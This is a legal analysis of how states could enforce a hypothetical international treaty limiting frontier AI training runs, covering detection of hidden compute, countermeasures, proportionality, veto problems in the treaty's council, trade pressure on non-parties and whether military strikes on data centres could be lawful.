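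Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 2,000 chips in the example are in the uncertain range. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret buildings. They also warn that a government could divide one run among several small sites. Accounting for the working hours of chips in a declared data centre can show that too few hours remain for a violation, but it does not reveal chips that R never declared.

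Much of the evidence will therefore come from spies and informers, and Article X makes the parties' own intelligence a key source. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, but it has no such duty towards E, F or A, so those three may have to act on an American or Chinese assurance they cannot check. If A acts and the assurance is wrong, A will have broken its treaty without an excuse.

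Courts make some allowance for secrecy. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice recognised that a state can seldom obtain direct proof of what happens on another's territory, so it allowed more liberal use of circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. An ally's unsupported claim of a breach would not meet that standard, but unexplained electricity use, a missing shipment of chips and a defector's account might together be enough.

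The parties could also rely on a breach that is easier to prove. If the Council orders an inspection and R keeps the building closed for two days, everyone can see that R has violated the treaty. But a refused inspection is less grave than a prohibited run, so it is less likely to injure every party and justifies only a milder response.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should escalate in steps, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. The law of countermeasures leads to a similar order. E can stop its sales on suspicion alone because it needs no legal excuse, while A should wait for better evidence.

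### Notice when a run lasts weeks

Suppose the three states learn of the run on the tenth day and notify R at once. R must give them clarification by the fifteenth. If the Council decides quickly, inspectors could be in the building by about the seventeenth, with twelve days of training left. R must also accept the inspectors, which gives it another chance to delay, although the technical body keeps lists of approved names.

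With 10,000 chips the same run would take less than six days. Even if another party noticed it on the second day, the training would finish before R's explanation was due. A company therefore has to choose between a slow run, which is easier to hide, and a fast one, which would end before the procedure in Article XI could stop it.

The states' notice under Article XI can also serve as the prior demand that Article 52 of the 2001 Articles requires, if it tells R to stop the run rather than just expressing concern. The states should then announce their countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although governments dispute whether this is required. F could skip this step under the exception for urgent measures. A could not easily use that exception, because suspending flights would put just as much pressure on R if A waited a week.

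None of the three measures is likely to stop the run, because the company already has its chips and governments seldom give in within two weeks. They matter more for what R does afterwards. R will still owe reparation once the training ends, which here would mean supervised deletion of the model and every copy. The three states should explicitly demand deletion, because Article XI includes monitoring and the surrender of hardware but not deletion.

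If the company has already published the model, R cannot undo the breach. The other states could still press R for compensation or for guarantees, such as the surrender of the hidden chips. If they keep their countermeasures in place when R can do nothing more to have them lifted, they are punishing R, which Article 49 does not allow.

### Proportionality to a risk that has not materialised

Article 51 requires countermeasures to be commensurate with "the injury suffered". In the example nobody has come to any harm, so the relevant comparison is with the danger that this particular breach added, rather than the total danger from frontier AI. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts think there is around a 10 percent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. Almost any economic measure looks small beside that, so using the total danger would justify freezing all of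 R's reserves over a late report.

On that measure R has a fair argument. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations because they expect models below that level to be safe, and they left a margin for better training methods. Models well above the limit were already in use when they wrote. But they cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that rate continued for eighteen months, a run of 5 × 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that took about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at the start. The estimate would be too high if the treaty's restrictions on research had slowed that progress. The states would need technical evidence about the model, which they are unlikely to have while the building is closed to them.

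The other two considerations in Article 51, the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question, give them a firmer basis. Each party gave up large training runs in return for an assurance that the others had done so too, and R secretly deprived them of that assurance. The *Air Service Agreement* tribunal likewise considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. A's suspension should easily pass this test. F's freeze is harder to defend if it covers all of R's reserves, because it could endanger a whole country's currency and essential imports over one company's training run. It would be easier to defend if F froze part of the money and increased the amount only if R refused an inspection. The draft has no procedure for coordinating such measures when many parties take them at once.

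### Withholding chips and destroying them

E can resume its sales on the day R complies. The lost time will still hurt R, because AI chips typically remain in use for only a few years, but Article 49 requires reversibility only "as far as possible". If another state destroyed chips that R already owns, R could not get them back by complying, so the threat of destruction might influence R but carrying it out would not. A state that destroyed chips on R's territory would also have to deal with the ban on the use of force.

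Some proposals would let foreign governments switch off a state's AI chips. Article VII of the draft mentions remote deactivation by the Executive Council, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest chips that deactivate themselves when they exceed a computing cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals under which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them, though he does not assume that such a system will exist. Scher and colleagues also mention, but left out of their draft, a "killswitch" that would let the United States or China permanently shut down the other's clusters, and a hardware lock that stops a chip unless several parties keep renewing its licence.

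Only the lock suits the law of countermeasures, because the parties can renew the licence as soon as R complies. A permanent shutdown, like destruction, cannot be reversed. If R had agreed in the treaty to either device and to the conditions for using it, the other parties would not need to rely on countermeasures, because they would be exercising a right that R had given them.

### Clauses that would remove the doubt

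The textbook chapter *State responsibility* observes that a treaty's "tailor-made" rules on responsibility generally prevail over the general law. Drafters could therefore settle in advance most of what E, F and A would otherwise have to argue about.

| Clause | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Every party is injured by any serious breach | Whether A may take countermeasures | Proof and proportionality |
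| Advance consent to listed non-forcible measures | Whether a listed measure needs an excuse | Whether the breach took place |
| A finding by a technical body first | Who judges the facts | What happens if the body is blocked |
| Limits on withdrawal | Whether R can escape by leaving | Whether states will join |

The first clause could provide that a training run above the limit, a hidden cluster or a refused inspection injures each party individually. A would then be an injured state and would not have to rely on Article 54. The clause would probably be acceptable to China and the United States, the two states whose agreement matters most, because neither would have to abandon its opposition to a right for non-injured states. It should name the breaches it covers, because if it referred only to "serious" breaches, the parties would dispute which ones were serious. Its disadvantage is that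 every party would expose itself to countermeasures from all the others, including rivals looking for a pretext.

R could go further and consent in advance to the other parties stopping chip sales, suspending air services with it and freezing its state assets up to a fixed amount after a defined breach. These measures would be lawful from the outset, so the conditions for countermeasures would apply only if the treaty repeated them. R would also have waived its immunity, so the dispute over immunity would not arise.

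The draft comes close to this but does not fully cover economic measures. Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes, and the parties promise not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. It also lists trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans as steps that should normally come first, but the parties do not promise to tolerate those. Read literally, the article commits R to accept a cyberattack on its data centre but not a freeze of its reserves. F could argue that R cannot object to a step that the treaty lists as a first resort, and a tribunal might agree. A's argument would be weaker because the list, though not exhaustive, does not mention air services. A sentence in the treaty extending the promise to measures like these would make both arguments unnecessary.

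A finding by a technical body would reduce the risk of acting on bad intelligence. Under the draft treaty, the Coalition Technical Body can compile documentation, but the Council decides whether a violation occurred. The treaty could instead let the body issue a provisional finding within three days. That finding would lapse after thirty days unless it was confirmed. The draft already has a similar rule that lets the body's director-general change training limits for thirty days without the Council's approval when delay would be dangerous.

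The treaty should also set out who is liable for a mistake, since otherwise A is. The parties could protect a state that relied on an official finding and compensate R from a common fund. But requiring a finding could leave the parties worse off than having no such requirement, because anyone able to block the finding could also block countermeasures that the general law permits. The treaty should therefore let parties act at their own risk if the body has made no finding by a fixed date.

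R might also announce that it is leaving the treaty, but it could not make the run in the example lawful by giving notice halfway through. Article XV of the draft requires twelve months' notice, and during that time R must remove its large clusters from its territory or disable them. Finke recommends only four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that the parties can leave in time if a state outside the treaty starts to catch up. Either period is much longer than the run.

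R's departure would still end its duty to keep later runs below the limit. The draft has no provision for what happens if the twelve months expire and R has kept its chips. A clause could delay R's exit until it has given up the chips and made reparation for earlier breaches, and keep the agreed measures available until then. But governments may not accept such terms. Finke expects them to prefer an agreement with a plausible way to leave, and thinks they are more likely to violate one that preserves too little sovereignty.

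### The veto in the Executive Council

After the five-day exchange, almost everything in Article XI requires both the United States and China to agree. Either can block an inspection, a finding of violation or a call for sanctions. If R is an ally of China, China can protect it as Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. If R is itself the United States or China, it can block a finding against itself, because the draft does not exclude an interested member from the decision. The UN Charter is stricter on paper, since it requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement.

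The draft also mentions an appeal to the Security Council, but the same two states and three others have vetoes there. The Executive Council can admit new members, which would make it more representative but also give each new member a veto.

A deadlock probably does not remove a party's right to take individual countermeasures under the test in the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, because the draft shows no intention to exclude the general law of responsibility. A party "may" raise a concern under Article XI, but no provision obliges it to wait for the outcome. Article XII lets a single party act before the Council reviews the action. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

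R could object that the parties gave up the right to impose sanctions on their own when they empowered the Council to call for them. This argument is weak because a deadlocked Council has not decided that R complied with the treaty. The deadlock can also protect a party that overreacts, since the Council needs the same consensus to find that a Protective Action was unnecessary or disproportionate.

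Preserving the right to take countermeasures helps A only if A is an injured state or if customary law gives non-injured states a right that Article 54 does not state. Under the current draft, a Council member friendly to R can therefore block a finding and leave A with uncertainty that the treaty could have removed. Drafters could solve this by reversing the consensus rule, so that a finding by the technical body stands unless every Council member rejects it. The WTO adopts panel reports this way, and the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran had a similar effect by letting a veto block continued sanctions relief. Neither the United States nor China could then block a finding against itself without the support of every other member, and both may refuse the clause for that reason.

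Even with a clear right, A could do little against either of them. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless the parties can switch off one another's chips. If R were the United States, suspending flights might hurt A's own airline more than R. E would have more influence if American companies depended on its chips, and under the draft E would probably need no excuse to stop selling them.

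## States outside an AI treaty, and the use of force

Suppose state N never joined the treaty. A company there starts the same training run as the company in R, five times over the draft's limit, and N's government sees no reason to hide it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a state outside a treaty has no rights or duties under it unless it consents. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching rule for treaties with international organisations, calls this a fundamental principle of international law. For duties, Article 35 also requires that the parties intended to bind the outside state and that it accepted expressly in writing.

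N has therefore not breached the treaty, so the treaty's members have no breach to answer with countermeasures. Article 54 of the 2001 Articles does not help them on any reading, because it concerns which states may respond to a wrongful act. N has not committed one, since it never owed the training limit to anyone. Even if every government accepted third-party countermeasures, A would still break its air agreement with N by suspending flights in response to the training run.

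India and Pakistan, for example, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no government could accuse them of breaking it when both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Security Council still condemned the tests, and the United States ended most of its aid to India and opposed World Bank loans.

### What could put N in breach

The most promising candidate is the customary duty of a state not to let its territory become a source of serious harm to others. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged land in the US state of Washington. A state can meet this duty by exercising diligence, even if harm still occurs. In a separate 2001 text on preventing such harm, the International Law Commission defined risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which helps the case against N. But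 the text covers only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. Unlike fumes, a trained model may cross a border as a file, and the harm then depends on what the model or its users do.

A data centre's pollution fits the duty more easily. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, a preprint, estimates first-year "leakage" from its sample of data centres at 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and argues that this amounts to appreciable harm. Under present law, N might more readily be in breach because of the electricity used for the training run than because of the model itself.

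Writers who apply the duty to AI itself are cautious. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed on their territory. It also notes that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and that an agent's actions may be unpredictable. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes the law as moving towards judging cyber operations by their effects and by reasonable foreseeability instead of by intent. That would make N's good intentions a weaker excuse, but it would matter mainly after damage had occurred. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) proposes principles that a new legal regime for cross-border AI harm could borrow from nuclear liability and vaccine compensation schemes, such as strict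 liability and pooled funds.

The coalition wants to stop N before it causes harm, but N would not breach a duty to prevent harm until the harm occurred. Duties to assess a risk and warn neighbours apply earlier. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the environmental impact of a road near Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. By analogy, N might be in breach if it allowed the run without studying the danger. But a countermeasure against that breach could press N only to carry out the study, not to abandon the run.

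Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest argument that states are already legally obliged to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage, and argue that it now applies well beyond the environment. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. They argue that a threat need not be imminent, and that the duty also covers people abroad who are endangered by activity on the state's territory.

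Each step is open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 WTO panel that considered it unsettled whether the precautionary principle was a rule of general international law. On imminence, they rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait islanders in ten to fifteen years. But the Committee did not find a violation of the right to life, because it thought that period left Australia time to act. It ruled for the islanders on other rights. On duties to people abroad, Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declined to go that far in a case that young people in Portugal brought over the emissions of 32 other countries.

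The biggest difficulty is that a duty to regulate AI would not in itself require a state to stay below 10^24 operations. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take, so N could license its AI companies, require safety tests and then approve the run, and still have a respectable argument that it had complied.

A new customary rule could be that specific, because a treaty rule can become binding on outsiders as custom. In 1969 the International Court of Justice said this requires extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule especially affects. If N has a frontier AI industry, it is one of those states. N could also escape the rule by objecting consistently while the rule was forming, unless the rule became peremptory.

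There is little sign of such a rule yet. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposed a new international agency, which he called hypothetical, to enforce red lines against weaponised or uncontainable AI. More than 300 experts and 90 organisations have called for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, according to Just Security. Experts cannot make customary law, and their request for an agreement suggests that the rule does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence, which would also be new law.

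The existing duties are clearer for military AI. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) includes an argument that states must take reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable violations of the law of armed conflict, starting when an AI system is designed. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that states owe compliance with the fundamental rules of that law to the international community as a whole. But N's duty to build lawful weapons does not limit the size of a commercial model.

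Even if N breached one of these duties, most members of the AI treaty would have only a shared legal interest in it. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court treated the duty to prevent environmental harm as owed to all states, and it has long said the same of basic human rights. A's right to suspend flights would then depend on whether non-injured states may take countermeasures, which Article 54 leaves open.

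The Security Council could bind N more directly. In 2004 it ordered all states, whatever treaties they had joined, to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A similar resolution on large training runs would oblige N to stop them. A coalition led by the United States and China would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. That would be difficult, but much quicker than waiting for customary law to develop.

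### Pressure that needs no breach

Members can take many measures against N without accusing it of breaking the law, because general international law does not oblige them to trade with it. Article VI of the draft creates a presumption against selling AI chips or the machines that make them to outsiders. Scher and colleagues add that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips through the cloud or using AI models remotely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, suggests banning imports of AI services from outside countries and limiting raw materials for their AI industry. Members can usually refuse new investment too, unless an investment treaty guarantees access.

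These measures could hurt N more than most countermeasures. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. If the Netherlands and Taiwan's government both joined, N would struggle to replace its chips as they aged. As in R's case, the measures would not stop a run already under way.

The limits come mainly from trade agreements. If N belongs to the WTO, GATT generally forbids other members from banning exports to it or treating it worse than they treat other members. Article VI of the AI treaty also covers advanced chips for uses other than AI, which parties may sell to outsiders only as the treaty's technical body authorises. That could affect N's makers of phones and cars. Bans on AI services come under a separate WTO agreement, and their legality depends on which services each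 member promised to open.

GATT's security exception, Article XXI, is the obvious defence. It lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other supplies for armed forces, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each member judges all of this for itself, but WTO panels disagree. In the 2019 transit dispute between Russia and Ukraine, the panel itself decided whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency broadly, as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and required the measure to be a plausible way to protect the member's security interests.

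In December 2022, however, another panel rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it did not consider worldwide overcapacity in steel an emergency in international relations. A coalition could justify withholding chips that N's army would use. For other chips, it would have to show a crisis between states, and a worldwide technological danger may not be enough. Members that had threatened to bomb N would find it easier to prove a crisis than members that had not.

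WTO law may constrain governments less in practice than its rules suggest. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing. China challenged American controls on chip exports in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security.

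Article XX, a different exception, covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. Druzin and colleagues point to the *Asbestos* ruling of 2001, in which the Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The ruling helps the coalition because experts disagree about the danger of AI. But Article XX does not permit arbitrary discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The coalition could answer that its members' chips go into monitored facilities and N's would not. This answer works unless N offers to accept the same monitoring without joining.

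Earlier treaties have treated outsiders similarly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to ban trade with non-parties in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments in the Kimberley Process, a scheme to exclude diamonds that finance rebel wars, agreed to trade rough diamonds only with one another, and they obtained a WTO waiver for this restriction in 2003. WTO members normally decide by consensus, but a waiver formally needs the support of only three-quarters of them, so N could not veto one alone. States drafting an AI treaty would be wise to ask for a waiver too.

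If pressure fails, members may want to leave the treaty. Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which allows a party to withdraw under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and parties to a treaty with rules for denying chips to outsiders plainly foresaw this one. The members would probably have to use the treaty's own withdrawal clause.

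### The plea of necessity

A state whose measure fits no exception might plead necessity under Article 25 of the 2001 Articles. Necessity can excuse a breach even if the other state has done nothing wrong, so it could in principle excuse a measure against N. The best-known example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside British waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no state protested.

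A state can plead necessity only if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. It cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation it broke excludes the plea.

Human survival is surely an essential interest, but the peril must also be imminent, which is hard to show. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, Hungary argued that the Danube dams threatened Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent, but only if it is already certain and inevitable, and it found Hungary's fears too uncertain. A 10 percent chance of extinction from future AI in general does not show that N's particular run will end in disaster. The precautionary principle explains why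 a government may regulate its own companies before the science is settled, but the Court has not let it replace the conditions for breaking a promise to another state.

A's suspension of flights would fail for a simpler reason: it would not stop the run. A remote operation that paused the company's computers without damaging them would be a better candidate for a plea of necessity. Germany and the Netherlands have both accepted in statements on cyber operations that necessity may occasionally justify such a response. But N could object that a member with its own frontier AI companies helped create the danger. If that objection succeeds, the plea will be open mainly to countries such as A, which has no AI industry and is probably least able to carry out the operation.

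### "Protective Actions" under Article XII

Necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. Article XII of the draft nevertheless lets any single party take "Protective Actions", up to military attacks on AI hardware, if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence or imminently intends to. The target may be a party or a non-party, although the article describes the activity as "in violation of" provisions that a non-party never accepted. A state that has withdrawn can also be a target.

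Under the draft's safeguards, a party must normally try milder steps first. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not seek territory or a change of government.

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that the danger could develop too quickly for ordinary self-defence. They acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated, but they state it because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better if governments know the consequences in advance. Writing down the power to use force also lets them limit it. This last reason is good if Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are right that states would threaten to sabotage dangerous rival projects even without a treaty. But it does not show that international law permits the attacks.

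| Possible ground for an attack on AI hardware | Against a party | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | No, because they exclude force | No, and there may be no breach either |
| Consent given in the treaty | Arguable while the consent lasts | No |
| Self-defence | Only against an armed attack or, on a wider view, an imminent one | The same |
| Security Council authorisation | Yes | Yes |

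Consent is the drafters' best argument for attacks on parties. A state may allow foreign forces to act on its territory, and some treaties give permission in advance. The founding treaty of the African Union, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly must decide to intervene, whereas Article XII leaves the decision to one government. Consent given years earlier is also unlikely to remain valid if R objects on the day of the attack. R might break the AI treaty by objecting, but no state may use force to punish a treaty breach.

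N has not consented to anything, so an attack on it would have to qualify as self-defence. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force against any state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read those words literally. Others accept force against an imminent attack. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan took this view in 2005 and wrote that more distant threats were a matter for the Security Council. Training a model is not an armed attack on either view. N may not intend to attack anyone, and the coalition may fear only that N's company will lose control of its own system.

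Legal writers have tried to widen the right of self-defence, but not far enough to cover this case. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, discusses the disputed doctrine that a victim state may use force inside a country that is unwilling or unable to stop an armed group there. The doctrine applies only after the group has carried out an armed attack. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, come closer, because they would permit pre-emptive action against a latent threat that is not imminent. They call this conclusion "undeniably controversial", and the threat they have in mind is still one of grave force.

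The parties cannot create a right to use force against N by treaty. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their other agreements, so a government that bombed N could not rely on Article XII. The parties' promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression does not bind N. If the attack was unlawful, N could defend itself by force and ask its allies to help.

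The rule on peremptory norms could do more damage to the coalition. Article 53 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* makes a treaty void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it. The International Law Commission counts the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, although lawyers dispute whether a peremptory norm prohibits every lesser use of force. Article 44 of the Vienna Convention does not let the parties remove the offending clause and keep the rest. If Article XII authorised aggression against outsiders, the training limits and the inspections would be void too.

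The drafters could reply that Article XII refers to Article 51 of the Charter and should be read as staying within its limits. A court would probably prefer that reading because it would keep the treaty valid. But Article XII would then permit only attacks that the Charter already allows, and would add very little to the deterrence that Scher and colleagues consider essential.

Public warnings raise the same problem. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, urges governments to make clear in advance that they would use force, so that nobody miscalculates. Article 2(4) prohibits threats as well as attacks, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. If N joined the treaty because members had unlawfully threatened to bomb it, its consent would also be void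 under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, whereas economic pressure would not void it.

The same web page cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Scher and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, malware that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but the legal value of a precedent depends on how other states respond to it. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

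Reactions in 2025 were more divided. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while the BRICS group of emerging powers called the strikes on Iran a violation of international law. President Macron of France, who shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, said the American strikes had no legal basis. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, a narrower claim than a right to stop any dangerous technology. After the second war began in February 2026, the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* accused Washington of treating the ban on force as optional. It expressed concern that other governments would retreat "once again, into diplomatic ambiguity". Such ambiguity may encourage another attack, but it is poor evidence that states accept a new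 right of pre-emption. Iraq and Iran were both parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when their facilities were attacked, so neither case is a precedent for striking a state that never joined.

Even a state acting in lawful self-defence would have to choose its targets under the law of armed conflict. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action or is intended for such use. If a facility serves both soldiers and civilians, the attacker must also weigh the harm to the civilians who depend on it. A company's training run may be very dangerous without contributing to military action. Article XII is looser, since it calls for parties to minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

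The drafters could protect the rest of the treaty by limiting Article XII to measures consistent with the UN Charter and referring any proposal for force against a non-party state to the Security Council. They would lose the threat of a quick attack by a single state, the part of the article they value most as a deterrent.
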